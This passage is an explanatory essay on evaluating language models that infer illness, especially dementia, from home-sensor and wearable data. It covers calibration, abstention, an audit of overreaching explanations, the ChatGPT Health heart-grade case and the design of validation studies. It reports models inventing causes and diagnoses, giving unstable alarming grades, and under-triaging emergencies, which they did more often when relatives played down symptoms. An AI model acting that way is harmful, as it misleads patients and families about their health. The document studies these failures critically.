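The slope corrects estimates that are too extreme or too close to 50%. With an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5, a stated 90% becomes 75%, and a stated 99% becomes 91%. The intercept moves every estimate up or down. Adjusting estimates from the group with 75% impaired to the group with 5% impaired requires an intercept of about −4.04 and a slope of 1. This divides all the odds by 57 and turns the 92% into 17%.

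Fitting both the slope and the intercept is called Platt scaling. Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature, and divides the model's scores for the possible answers by it. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 has the same effect as a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0. Because the intercept stays at 0, temperature scaling can correct general overconfidence but not a change in prevalence.

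After temperature scaling, two small models in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) had an expected calibration error of about 0.06 on medical exam questions. Their confidence therefore roughly matched their accuracy, but they answered only 56% to 58% of the questions correctly.

None of these formulas adds information about a patient. If the slope is positive, patients stay in the same order of risk, so the AUC does not change. If the model states 93.7% for everyone, recalibration can only replace it with another single number. Sharma and colleagues make the related point that rescaling alone can't repair errors caused by missing evidence.

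The formula also has to be fitted to data from people like those who will use the system, with similar sensors and a proper diagnosis for each person. If the condition is rare, this requires a large sample. If a clinic assesses 200 people and finds ten impaired, the 95% interval for the prevalence runs from about 3% to 9%. A positive result from the model above could then mean a chance of impairment anywhere from about 10% to 28%. The clinic would have to check the corrected numbers on a separate set of people, and repeat the work whenever the model or sensors change.

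### When the model should give no answer

A system can leave uncertain cases unanswered. *DepressLLM* (2025) tested this approach with a language model that looked for depression in people's written accounts of their lives. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers to trust, so the researchers calculated a score from token probabilities instead. Accuracy rose from 72.8% when the model answered every case to 80.0% when it answered only the 67.7% of cases with the highest scores.

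Those figures imply that accuracy on the remaining third was about 58%. Leaving these cases out avoids many errors, but someone still has to assess those people. Reporting only the 80% would overstate how well the system works for a clinic that has to deal with every patient.

Declining to answer is also a separate skill from estimating confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (2026) notes that a model may state low confidence and still give a diagnosis, because its training favours answering. It recommends testing models on pairs of cases, one with enough information and one without, and measuring both their confidence and whether they answer. Consistent with this, GPT-5 had the best-calibrated confidence on the exam questions but chose "insufficient information" less often than three of the other four models.

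It is therefore safer to have separate software, rather than the model, decide when to withhold a result. The software can count the valid days in a record and withhold the result if there are too few. It can also withhold the result for a person unlike anyone in the recalibration data, such as someone who shares a home when everyone in the data lived alone.

When a model declines to make a prediction, what should happen next depends on why it declined. Sharma and colleagues distinguish cases where the symptoms fit several conditions, which call for more tests, from unusual cases where the model itself is unreliable, which should go to a clinician. A probability near 50% doesn't show which kind of case it is.

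The clinic also needs a threshold for acting on the answers it does receive. If it considers a missed case four times as harmful as a false alarm, it should refer people whose probability of impairment is above 20%. The woman's probability, 17%, is just below that. With that threshold and a prevalence of 5%, a yes-or-no answer from this model would never justify a referral by itself, though it could justify a phone call or a short cognitive test.

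People whose records are too poor to analyse also need a follow-up, because the gaps may reflect their cognition, as in the smartphone study. If the woman stopped charging her phone because she kept forgetting, someone should contact her when the model returns "no result".

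## Explanations that say more than the data show

Along with an answer and a probability, a model usually gives a reason, such as "she seems to be withdrawing from her friends". A phone log can show that the woman made fewer calls, but not why. The reason comes from the model's general knowledge of what such changes often mean.

*Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "epistemic overreach" for explanations that imply more than the available data can justify. For example, a model overreaches if it attributes a student's quiet Tuesday to stress when nothing in the record suggests stress, even if the student really was stressed.

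### An audit of 14,922 explanations

The audit, from May 2026, used records from three studies of American students: GLOBEM, College Experience and StudentLife (a ten-week study of 48 students). Zhu and colleagues picked 829 days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood fell well below that student's recent average. They gave three small models data for each of these days and the two days before it, and asked what may have contributed to the drop.

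Each model generated six explanations for each day, one for each combination of three amounts of data and two prompts. The open prompt was a request for an explanation, with mild reminders such as to flag weak evidence. Under the bounded prompt, the model had to use only the listed data, propose only causes that could be traced to them, acknowledge gaps, and separate observations from interpretations.

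Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each explanation by answering 16 yes-or-no questions about five kinds of overreach. The table shows how often it answered "yes" under the open prompt, as a range across the three datasets. The examples are invented.

| Kind of overreach | Example | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported cause | "Exam pressure kept you awake." | 30–39% |
| Too much confidence | "This clearly reflects a difficult week." | 23–26% |
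| Unsupported diagnosis or mental state | "You may be heading for burnout." | 17–22% |
| Ignoring missing data | Treating a day with no phone data as a day without phone use | 2–4% |
| Wrong order of events | Blaming Tuesday's bad night on Wednesday's exam | Almost none |

Three of the questions concerned causes, so these figures are averages over three possible faults. This means at least 30% to 39% of the explanations had one or more of these faults.

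The overall score is the share of the 16 questions answered "yes". The next table gives the average under the open prompt, then under the bounded prompt.

| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | College Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
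| All three | 0.168 → 0.098 | 0.139 → 0.083 | 0.142 → 0.090 |

A score of 0.168 means between two and three faults per explanation. The scores look low partly because four of the 16 questions were about the order of events, which the models rarely got wrong.

The bounded prompt cut the average score by about 40%, but most of that reduction came from GPT-5-nano, and some explanations still overreached. For a student who had barely moved and had slept for almost 14 hours, Llama wrote under the bounded prompt that it could not determine the reason, then suggested some anyway. Cautious wording does not solve the problem either, because "this may suggest stress" still introduces stress without evidence.

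### How far to trust the scores

The audit was strict because both prompts invited speculation by asking what may have contributed to the day, yet Claude had instructions not to use common sense to fill gaps in the evidence. A reasonable guess that a student was tired could therefore count as overreach. The audit was also lenient, because even the open prompt included reminders and a summary of the missing data, which an ordinary health app might not provide. This help may be why the models so rarely ignored gaps.

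Two of the researchers independently rated 100 of the explanations. They agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach, and 86% of the time on individual questions. Agreement on individual questions would be high even by chance, because "yes" answers were uncommon. Two people who each answered "yes" to a random 12% of the questions would agree 79% of the time. The paper also gives no figure for how well Claude's ratings matched the researchers', so the differences between prompts are more reliable than the absolute rates.

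Many of the days may have needed no explanation beyond the student's normal day-to-day variation. The cutoff was one standard deviation below the student's average, and if daily values follow a bell curve, about one day in six falls that low.

At least one record was wrong, listing 25.67 hours of sleep for a single day. The processed data had marked that day as one of poor sleep, and GPT-5-nano suggested possible causes. None of the 16 questions asks whether the model flagged an impossible value, so an explanation that treats a sensor fault as real behaviour could score well.

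### Why more data did not reliably help

The smallest set of data covered activity, sleep and mood. The second added data such as calls, screen use and conversation. The third added location and the university calendar or, for StudentLife, the student's own classes and deadlines. A model with more facts might have less need to guess.

Under the open prompt, the average score in StudentLife barely changed as the models were given more data, from 0.170 with the least to 0.168 with the most. It fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in College Experience. Within GLOBEM, Llama's score fell from 0.123 to 0.016, while GPT-5-nano's rose from 0.193 to 0.215.

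The likely reason is that extra data can make an explanation plausible without showing that it is true. If a student slept badly two days before a deadline, a model with access to the deadline can easily attribute the bad sleep to it, but the record would look the same if a noisy neighbour had kept the student awake. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the risk is highest when the data are rich enough to make an explanation plausible but too limited to establish a cause.

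Llama's very low scores are not necessarily a success. The questions did not cover whether an explanation was useful, so a model that only repeated the numbers would score zero, and a small model given a long record may do this.

Collecting more data also reduces the person's privacy. If a family adds location tracking to the woman's log in the hope of a better explanation, the new explanation may be more detailed but still a guess.

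### What small models can tell us about larger ones

The audit's rates don't apply to the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable than the three it tested. But the central problem it found remains, because no model can find the cause of a bad night in a record that doesn't contain it. A better model could improve only by reporting more often that the cause is unknown.

The evidence from the three models is mixed. GPT-5-nano overreached most under the open prompt but improved most under the bounded one. More capable models may therefore write more elaborate explanations by default but also stop doing so when instructed, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

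*HiMe* (July 2026) had newer models write a health report from a person's wearable data, then compared it with the person's own account of fatigue, readiness and stress. The best model scored 46%. Gemini 3.5 Flash led on single questions about the data with a score of 0.94 but scored 14.6% on the reports, which shows that a model can read the data well and still be wrong about how someone feels. The test measured accuracy rather than whether the models claimed more than the data show, but a model that is usually wrong about a person's stress has little basis for using stress as an explanation.

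### Rewriting an explanation

Suppose a model reads the woman's four-week log and writes this for her daughter (the text is invented):

> Your mother is withdrawing from her friends. Her calls have dropped from ten a week to two, and her nights have become restless. This pattern suggests low mood or early memory problems.

Only the fall in calls is in the log. The log doesn't record whom she called, and "withdrawing" implies that she chose to call less. The box records nothing in the evening or at night, so the restless nights are made up. The last sentence then uses the claims about withdrawal and restless nights to support two possible diagnoses.

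Zhu and colleagues suggest that systems show separately what the sensors observed, what is missing, what the data weakly suggest and what no one can conclude from them. A version with three parts could look like this:

| | Rewritten explanation |
|---|---|
| Observed | The box recorded ten phone calls in the first week and two in the fourth. It worked on all seven days of both weeks. |
| Inferred | She may be phoning less from the living room during the day. This is a guess from one month of data. |
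| Unknown | Whether she phones from another room or in the evening, whom she calls, how she sleeps, and whether her hearing, mood or memory has changed. The log can't show why the calls fell. |

The new version is less satisfying to read, but it gives the daughter a reason to ask her mother about the calls. If her mother has started using a mobile phone in the bedroom, the daughter can add that to the record, and the next explanation can take it into account. The researchers in the audit did not show such explanations to users, so they did not test whether people find them useful or trust them appropriately.

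Software can enforce part of this format by filling in the "observed" row directly from the data and rejecting any sentence about sleep when the record has no night-time data. Judging whether "withdrawing" claims more than the data show is harder to automate.

### A heart graded from F to B

The best-known consumer case involves a smartwatch and heart health. In January 2026, OpenAI gave people on a waiting list access to ChatGPT Health, which could connect to their Apple Health data and medical records. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, gave it ten years of Apple Watch data, including 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted his account as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

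Fowler asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and got an F. After he connected his medical records, the grade rose to a D. When he repeated the question, the grade varied between F and B. His doctor rejected the F and considered him at low risk of a heart attack. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called the analysis "baseless".

Several errors contributed to the grades:

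- **An estimate read as a measurement.** ChatGPT relied heavily on VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, while the watch only estimates it. Apple says it has validated its fitness measures, but independent researchers found that the estimates were 13% too low on average. At that rate, a true value of 40 would appear as about 35.
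- **A change of device read as a change in the body.** Fowler's resting heart rate shifted sharply whenever he got a new watch. ChatGPT treated the shifts as real. It had also advised him to see a doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate, which may have had the same cause.
- **Noisy data given too much weight.** ChatGPT also emphasised heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which Topol considered too imprecise to be a main factor.
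- **Forgotten facts.** Across conversations, ChatGPT lost track of Fowler's age, gender and some recent vital signs, and it sometimes left out his blood tests. Age and sex are basic to any estimate of heart risk.

Anthropic's Claude, given the same kind of data, gave Fowler's heart a C, and between a C and a B− when he asked again. It also gave his VO2 max a D+ without questioning the estimate enough. Its answers varied less, but they relied on some of the same weak evidence.

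This was one man's test, and he never had his VO2 max measured in a laboratory. There is also no agreed definition of a B for heart health, so some variation in grades for the same heart is understandable. But most people would respond very differently to an F than to a B.

### Why answers change between runs

Chatbots usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different replies. The system also has to select what to look at in a ten-year record. OpenAI told Fowler that it could not reproduce the large swings, but that ChatGPT might weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. The company said it was working to make answers more stable before a wider release. Anthropic said that some variation is inherent in chatbots.

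A user can check for this by asking the same question several times in new conversations. If the grade changes while the data stay the same, the change can't be due to the person's health. A single reply can't show this variation, so Fowler would have had no reason to doubt a B if that had been the first answer.

Researchers have begun to measure this directly. *AskWearables* (2026) tests nine models on personal wearable data and reports the share of tasks on which every run gave exactly the same answer. It also includes five tasks whose only correct answer is "unknown". However, the researchers repeated only questions whose answer was a single stored value, not those that needed more interpretation, such as questions about trends, which are closer to what Fowler asked.

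Code could calculate a fixed set of figures for the model, which would remove one source of variation. But a system that always treated the low VO2 max estimate as accurate would give Fowler the same wrong grade every time.

### The defence of the product

MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* contrasted Fowler's experience with that of Amy Gleason, an adviser to the US agency that runs Medicare. Gleason's daughter has a rare autoimmune disease, and a clinical trial had turned her down because she also had ulcerative colitis. She uploaded her medical records to ChatGPT Health and asked for another trial. It suggested the same trial, because the records seemed to describe a different form of colitis that would not exclude her. It also found an old biopsy note recommending a check for autoimmune disease, which Gleason said no one had seen.

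The article doesn't report whether doctors agreed about the colitis or whether the trial accepted her. Even so, finding an overlooked note in a long medical file is valuable, and a doctor can check it in minutes. Fowler asked for an overall judgement from imprecise measurements, which is harder to check. He too found ChatGPT useful for narrower tasks, such as plotting his data or showing how his activity changed after he had children.

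Gleason also argued that "today is the dumbest these models will ever be", although she recommended using them with a doctor. The models have improved since, but better reasoning would help interpret Fowler's data only if the system knew when he had changed watches and how their measurements differed.

### How the product works now

OpenAI released Health in ChatGPT to adults in the United States on July 23, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians tested the feature extensively before release, and the company's newer models are better at asking for missing context and explaining uncertainty. Users can review the conditions and medicines on file, remove old ones and add family history. In November, Schwartz reported in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android* (2026) that the feature had reached Android phones.

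OpenAI warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date and that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The announcement gives no figures for how stable the answers are and does not mention measurement error in wearables or changes of device. No one appears to have published a repeat of Fowler's test on the current version, so it is unclear whether these faults remain.

ChatGPT can now use connected data in any conversation, such as one about restaurants or weekend plans, which changes how people encounter health inferences. By default, it asks for permission each time, but users can choose to always allow access.

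### What can happen to the person

Alarm is the most immediate harm. Fowler wrote that he "freaked out" when he got an F and went for a run. The OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* (2026) lists the case as an AI incident involving psychological and physical harm, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of the same test, so it adds no independent evidence. Fowler could call his doctor and a leading cardiologist, but a 78-year-old who reads that she may have dementia might wait months to see a specialist. Most people flagged by a screening test for a rare condition do not have it.

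False reassurance may be more dangerous. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test with 60 written cases, each under 16 conditions. In 52% of emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough. It correctly recommended hospital for strokes, but for some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change when family or friends played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. This matters for dementia because relatives often attribute early signs to age.

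Newer models may do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in four of 50 high-risk breathing cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in 11. The two tests used different cases, so they can't show how much ChatGPT has improved. Both used written symptoms, whereas a sensor log might contain no sign of an emergency.

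Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT told me I was pregnant. It was dead wrong* reports on a lawsuit alleging serious physical harm. A Florida pastor claims that ChatGPT called his dizziness and pelvic pain "nothing dangerous" and advised him to stay in a recliner. Weeks later, he was in intensive care with a blood clot in his lungs. No court had ruled on the claim when the article appeared in July 2026.

Needless tests are harder to identify. Fowler's doctor ordered another blood test, which included a check for a risk factor that neither chatbot had mentioned. MedCity News asked whether the test was necessary or was partly meant to reassure Fowler. It may have been worthwhile anyway. A full memory-clinic assessment prompted by an unsupported explanation would cost much more than a blood test.

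There is little direct evidence of **stigma** because none of these tests followed people after they received a label. In the audit, however, models volunteered labels of illness or distress when asked only about an unusual day. A dementia label is especially hard to dispute because the woman's family could take her objection as a sign that she lacks insight into her decline.

A model can infer illness without a person's consent even when that person has agreed to the sensors. The woman may have accepted the box so that her family would know if she fell, without agreeing to a monthly assessment of her memory. In a shared home, the box also records people who never agreed to it. Privacy settings such as OpenAI's protect the account owner, but if the daughter uploads the log, she is the one who gives permission. The family could avoid this by asking the woman beforehand which questions the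 model may answer, who may see the answers, and whether she wants to know them herself.

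## Designing a validation study

Even if the woman agrees to the sensors and to the question about her memory, her doctor needs to know whether the answer is worth acting on. The maker of the box may call it "validated", but that word has several meanings. According to *Modernizing and designing evaluation frameworks for connected sensor technologies in medicine*, a drug company may mean that a product complies with quality rules, while others mean that its measurements are accurate or that its software meets its specifications. A product could meet all of these standards and still be useless for detecting dementia.

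The nine steps below would take a home-sensor dementia screen from a claim to routine use. The example is the box in the woman's living room, with a language model that reads four weeks of activities.

### 1. State the claim

"Detects early dementia" is too vague to test. A testable claim might look like this (the wording is invented):

> Among people aged 65 or over with no dementia diagnosis, four weeks of recordings from one living-room box identify those who have dementia. The family doctor receives the result and offers everyone flagged a short cognitive test within a month.

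This specifies the condition, the people, the user and the next step, and a change to any of them changes the study. If the daughter receives the result instead of the doctor, the researchers also have to test what she understands and does. If the next step is a short test, a false alarm is much less of a burden than if it is a brain scan. The practice also has to be able to carry out that step. A model with 80% sensitivity and specificity flags 230 of every 1,000 people when 5% have dementia. A practice with time for only 100 tests would need a stricter threshold, which would miss more cases.

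The claim should be about dementia in general, not Alzheimer's disease specifically. *Digital Biomarkers for Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease* (Ullah, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) advises reading most sensor signals as signs of a change in function or a raised risk, not of a specific disease, unless researchers have checked the signals against biomarkers.

### 2. Check the sensor, the measure and the claim separately

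In *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020) divide the evaluation of a sensor product into three stages. They intended the stages mainly for clinical trials of new treatments, but the stages also suit screening for illness at home.

| Stage | Question | A test for the living-room box |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the sensor record correctly? | On a workbench, engineers place objects at known distances from several boxes and check the readings. |
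| Analytical validation | Does the software turn the readings into the right measure? | In real homes, researchers compare the phone calls in the log with those an observer counts. |
| Clinical validation | Does the measure identify the condition in the intended people? | Researchers compare the model's answers with full clinical assessments. |

Usually only the manufacturer can do the first stage, because outsiders rarely have access to the unprocessed signal. The software's developer normally does the second. Goldsack and colleagues warn that companies may test their software only on a few healthy people in a laboratory, so a step counter that works for those people may fail for someone who uses a walking frame.

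The comparison in the second stage is only as accurate as its reference. A sleep diary, for example, records only what people remember of the night. Checking a new device against the previous version is also risky, because any error in the old device carries over and can grow with each generation.

Checking each stage separately helps researchers find the cause of a failure. If the model misses people with dementia, the log may have miscounted their phone calls, or they may not have been making fewer calls. The recogniser in *ADMarker* identified only 56% of new participants' activities correctly when it had no labelled data from their homes. A screen that relied on it would already have many errors at the second stage, before it tried to detect dementia.

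A language model can work at both of the later stages, first summarising the log and then inferring illness from the summary. Researchers can check the summary against counts that ordinary software computes from the log, and score the inference separately.

### 3. Fix the whole system in advance

A small change in wording can change a language model's answers, so the researchers need to settle the following before they see any test results:

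- the version of the activity recogniser and the rules that turn its output into text
- the full prompt, including any guidance or solved examples
- the exact version of the language model and its settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words
- the number of runs per person and the rule for combining them
- the threshold for flagging someone
- the minimum number of valid days, and what happens to people who fall short

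Researchers should develop the prompt and choose the threshold on one group of people, publish a dated plan, and then test on another group. Suppose they instead tried 20 prompts that gave random answers on the same 50 people, half of them impaired. The prompts would average 50% accuracy, but the best would typically reach about 63%. Reporting only that one would make guessing look modestly accurate. HDTwin and Cog-TiPRO do not make clear which participants were used to refine their systems, so their results may be inflated in a similar way.

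In *Multimodal AI for Alzheimer Disease Diagnosis*, Yu, Mulholland and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of systems that combine several kinds of data. They could not judge whether the way the tested system was applied risked bias in 50 of the studies, because the papers described procedures and thresholds too poorly. They rated another 13 as high risk, leaving three studies with neither problem.

Recruitment takes months, and a company may withdraw or alter its language model in that time. Researchers can store the logs and run them all through the model in the same week, so that they use the same version for every participant.

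### 4. Recruit people as they would arrive

The quickest way to recruit for a dementia study is to take patients from a memory clinic and ask for healthy volunteers as controls. This tends to make a screen look better than it is, because it compares people whose illness is already obvious with people who are unusually well. Yu and colleagues rated 40 of the 66 studies they reviewed at high risk of bias in participant selection.

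*RADAR-AD* (Lentzen, Vairavan and colleagues, 2025) was a much more careful study than most, with 229 people at 13 European sites. Participants wore two wristbands for eight weeks, used several phone apps and took walking tests. Everyone in the Alzheimer's groups had evidence of amyloid. Participants also needed a smartphone and a partner, relative or friend willing to take part, and could not have another condition that might substantially affect their mobility, daily activities or social life. These rules make sense for testing whether devices can detect the disease at all, but they exclude many of the people likely to cause false alarms in real screening, such as a widower with bad knees and depression.

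For the living-room box, a few general practices could invite everyone the claim covers, or a random sample of them, and record who refuses. Everyone who takes part should have the same full assessment soon after the recording ends. If the study assessed only the people the model flagged, it would never find the cases the model had missed, and the model's sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

The clinicians making the diagnoses should not see the log or the model's answer. A specialist who knows the model has flagged someone may look harder for dementia, and the model's measured accuracy would then partly reflect its influence on the diagnosis.

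### How many people the study needs

To estimate sensitivity, researchers need enough people who have the condition. The usual formula is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 gives a 95% interval. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 points, n = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 people with dementia. If 5% of those recruited have dementia, the study needs to recruit 246 / 0.05, or about 4,900 people.

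| Study | People with the condition | People to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 5 points, 5% have the condition | 246 | 4,920 |
| Margin of 10 points instead | 62 | 1,240 |
| Margin of 2.5 points instead | 984 | 19,680 |
| Margin of 5 points, 20% have the condition | 246 | 1,230 |
| As in the first row, but a quarter of records are unusable | 246 with usable records | 6,560 |

The fourth row shows what might happen if the claim covered MCI as well as dementia. The study would be cheaper, but the task would be harder. The last row reflects data loss in *ADMarker*, which could not use the data of about a quarter of its participants. LLMSense would fail most of the steps in this procedure. It had 12 impaired people, which gives a margin of error of about 23 percentage points at a sensitivity of 80%.

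Full assessments are the main expense, and the researchers could do fewer by assessing everyone the model flagged and a random quarter of those it cleared. With a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, this would cut the number of assessments from 4,920 to about 2,080. Each missed case in the sample would count as four. But the sample would contain only about 12 missed cases, so the margin of error for sensitivity would grow from 5 percentage points to about 9. The assessors should see both groups mixed together so that they can't tell whom the model flagged.

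### 5. Compare the model with simpler methods

*RADAR-AD* shows why comparisons matter. It trained conventional models on each device's data and, for comparison, on either scores from conventional tests and questionnaires or the Amsterdam iADL, a questionnaire in which someone close to the person describes how they manage everyday tasks. All the models also received basic details such as age and education. "Prodromal" means that a person has amyloid and minor cognitive impairment.

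| Information | AUC, healthy or prodromal | AUC, healthy or mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Fitbit wristband, eight weeks | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Best device or app | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Amsterdam iADL questionnaire | 0.82 | about 0.96 |
| Scores from conventional assessments | 0.88 | about 0.96 |

The questionnaire did considerably better than eight weeks of wristband data. This may overstate its advantage somewhat, because the researchers grouped people partly by the Clinical Dementia Rating, which also relies on an informant's account of daily life. The questionnaire therefore repeated some of the information behind the diagnosis. Even so, anyone proposing a sensor has to show that it works better than asking a relative a few questions, or that it improves results when combined with those questions. In *RADAR-AD*, adding device data to the conventional scores improved results slightly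 in some comparisons.

Models given only basic details scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Lentzen and colleagues had recruited healthy people who matched the patients in age and sex, which made age look like a poor predictor. Age alone would do better among ordinary patients, because dementia becomes much more common with age.

A study of the living-room box should include at least these comparisons, all on the same people:

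| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Answering "no dementia" for everyone | Whether an accuracy figure means anything; this would score 95% if 5% have dementia |
| Age alone | Whether the log adds anything to a date of birth |
| The same prompt with no log | Whether the language model uses the recordings |
| A simple trained model using daily counts of each activity | Whether the screen needs a language model |
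| A brief cognitive test or a relative's questionnaire | Whether four weeks of recording are worth the trouble |
| Clinicians given the same log | Whether general knowledge can match clinical expertise at reading such records |

The last comparison is informative but artificial, since clinicians would normally question the woman and her family.

### 6. Report more than accuracy

The study report should give sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and a reliability diagram. The study should also test how well the language model's outputs agree between runs because, as *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* notes, the same input can produce different outputs.

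Overall agreement between runs can mislead, because most people are cleared every time. Suppose two runs each flag 230 of 1,000 people, but only 150 people are on both lists. The runs agree on 84% of people, yet the second run clears about a third of those flagged by the first. The share of flagged people whom a second run also flags is a more useful measure.

Missing data needs its own table, broken down by diagnosis. In *RADAR-AD*, a phone app called Mezurio asked people to tell and remember stories. The app provided data from 96% of healthy participants, 68% of those with prodromal disease and 46% of those with mild-to-moderate Alzheimer's. The Fitbit, which people only had to wear and charge, provided data from 99% of the healthy group and 93% of the mild-to-moderate group. The researchers stopped using a third tool, Altoida, in people with mild-to-moderate disease because the first 12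 had trouble with tasks such as drawing a circle on a smartphone.

Leaving out people with no result can make a model seem much more sensitive than it would be in use. Suppose that 49 of the 246 people with dementia have unusable records and the model detects 158 of the other 197. Its sensitivity is 80% among people with a result but only 64% among everyone with dementia. The second figure is closer to what a practice would see, unless the practice follows up people without a result separately.

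Results for subgroups matter too. For the box, the subgroups include people who live alone and people who don't, people with different levels of education, and people with depression or poor mobility. If a third of the 246 people with dementia live alone, the margin of error for sensitivity in that group is about 9 percentage points, so a study of this size could detect only large differences between groups.

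### 7. Test at new sites

*RADAR-AD* covered 13 sites and split participants at random into training and test groups. Most test participants therefore came from sites that were also in the training data, and the models used site as an input, so the results do not show whether the models would work at a new site. A stricter test would train on 12 sites, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each site.

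A zero-shot language model isn't trained on data from the study sites, but researchers still develop its prompt and choose its threshold using particular homes. When the model is tested at a new site, local staff should install the boxes without the researchers' help. The homes should also differ in ways that could matter, such as their size, the number of people living there and when people usually eat. If the model does badly, the researchers may adjust the threshold for that site, but they then need to test the adjusted version on additional people.

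Good results at several sites do not prove that a model is permanently valid. The *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, says that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A model has only been tested in certain people, at certain places and times.

### 8. Run silently, then measure what happens to people

In a silent run, the system operates during routine care, but nobody involved in that care sees its answers. This can expose problems that a research team would have fixed by hand, such as devices that lose their connection or records that arrive late. An unexpected share of people flagged is a useful early warning. If the practice expected 23% and the system flags 40%, either its patients or its data differ from those in the study.

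Saying nothing is ethically difficult when the record suggests immediate danger. The team should either tell participants beforehand that nobody is watching the log or arrange for someone to respond to specific emergencies.

The next step is a small live test in which doctors receive the model's answers and researchers observe how the doctors respond. Doctors may ignore the flags or trust them too much, and families may read them as diagnoses. A large randomised trial makes sense only after this test. It would compare people offered the screen with people receiving usual care, and measure outcomes such as quality of life, anxiety, strain on carers and emergency admissions. Counting new diagnoses is not enough, because a screen could produce many of them without helping anyone.

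The evidence so far on whether screening helps patients comes from cognitive tests, not sensors. When the US Preventive Services Task Force judged the evidence on cognitive screening insufficient in 2020, it had only one randomised trial of screening itself. That trial, IU CHOICE, included 4,005 older patients at primary care clinics in Indiana. After a year, patients offered screening had no better quality of life than the others. Screening did not make people more depressed or anxious a month later. Many of those who screened positive declined further assessment.

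Early diagnosis may still be useful despite this result, because such a trial averages any benefit over everyone screened. Suppose a practice screens 1,000 people, 50 of whom have dementia. The test flags 40 of the 50, and half of those accept an assessment. If diagnosis improves quality of life for each of those 20 people by 5 points on a 100-point scale, the average for all 1,000 rises by only 0.1 points, which few trials could detect.

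Alternatively, a study can screen everyone and randomly decide whose doctor receives a positive result. Only flagged people enter the comparison, so a benefit is easier to detect. But this design can't show whether a negative result falsely reassures people, and participants have to agree beforehand that the researchers may temporarily withhold a warning.

Whether screening helps also depends on treatment. The Task Force found that the available drugs improved test scores slightly, with uncertain practical importance, and that support for carers had small benefits. Its review predates the newer antibody drugs Leqembi and Kisunla, which Lentzen and colleagues say may slow the disease when given early. They add that an early diagnosis gives families time to plan for care, money and legal matters. These are good reasons to run new trials, but they don't show that a sensor screen would help,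 particularly since its flags are less reliable than the tests in IU CHOICE and more people would need follow-up to find each case.

### 9. Test again after every update

A new version of a language model may be worse at inferring illness even if it is better at most other tasks. To check, the team can keep a locked set of logs from people with known diagnoses and test each new version on those logs before anyone relies on its answers.

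Suppose the collection includes the 246 people with dementia. The old version found 197 of them. The new one finds 12 people the old version missed but misses 30 that it found, so the total falls to 179 and sensitivity falls from 80% to 73%. Because both versions read the same logs, the right comparison counts only the 42 people on whom they disagree. If the versions were equally sensitive, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would occur by chance less than once in 100 tests. Comparing the two 95% intervals, 75–85% and 67–78%, could hide this difference because they overlap.

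The same check should include people without dementia, since an update can also increase false alarms. It should be run after changes to the sensors, recogniser or prompt too.

If the team keeps rewriting the prompt until the new version passes, it is fitting the prompt to the logs in the collection, and the test is no longer independent. Sending the logs to an outside company may have the same effect if the company trains on them. The logs also become outdated as homes and devices change, so the team should regularly add newly assessed people. If a new version fails and the old one is no longer available, the practice has to stop screening until it has a version that passes. The team can avoid this by using a model whose files it can store.

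### What the guidelines ask for

Five current guidelines cover parts of this procedure. Four of them list what researchers should report, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge a study.

| Guideline | When it applies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI (2025) | Studies of how accurately an AI test identifies a condition | Where the data came from, how people labelled and processed them, testing on outside data, fairness |
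| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Studies that develop or test a prediction model | 27 items, including reasons for the sample size, blinding, missing data and results for key subgroups |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | Health studies that use a language model | 19 main items, including the model version, prompts, settings and thresholds |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging a prediction model or a study of one | 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they tested it |
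| DECIDE-AI (2022) | The first small tests in live care | 27 items, including intended users, place in the care pathway, safety and human factors |

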